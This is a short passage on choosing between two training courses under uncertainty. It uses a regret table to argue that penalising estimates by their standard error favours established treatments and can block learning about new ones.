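| Rule | Course A is better | Course B is better |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | \$171 | \$171 |
| Highest estimate minus one standard error | \$41 | \$463 |

An agency with no idea which course is better should choose the one with the higher estimate, for the same reason that the sign rule minimises maximum regret. The penalty helps only if the agency has reason to think that the common treatment is common because it works. An adaptive experiment gives such a reason, since the algorithm moved people towards treatments that did well. Clinical practice might too, if doctors abandoned the alternative after seeing it fail. But if a new course has few records only because it is new, the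 penalty favours the old course merely because it has more records. If the agency then offers only the old course, it never collects the data that could show the new one is better.
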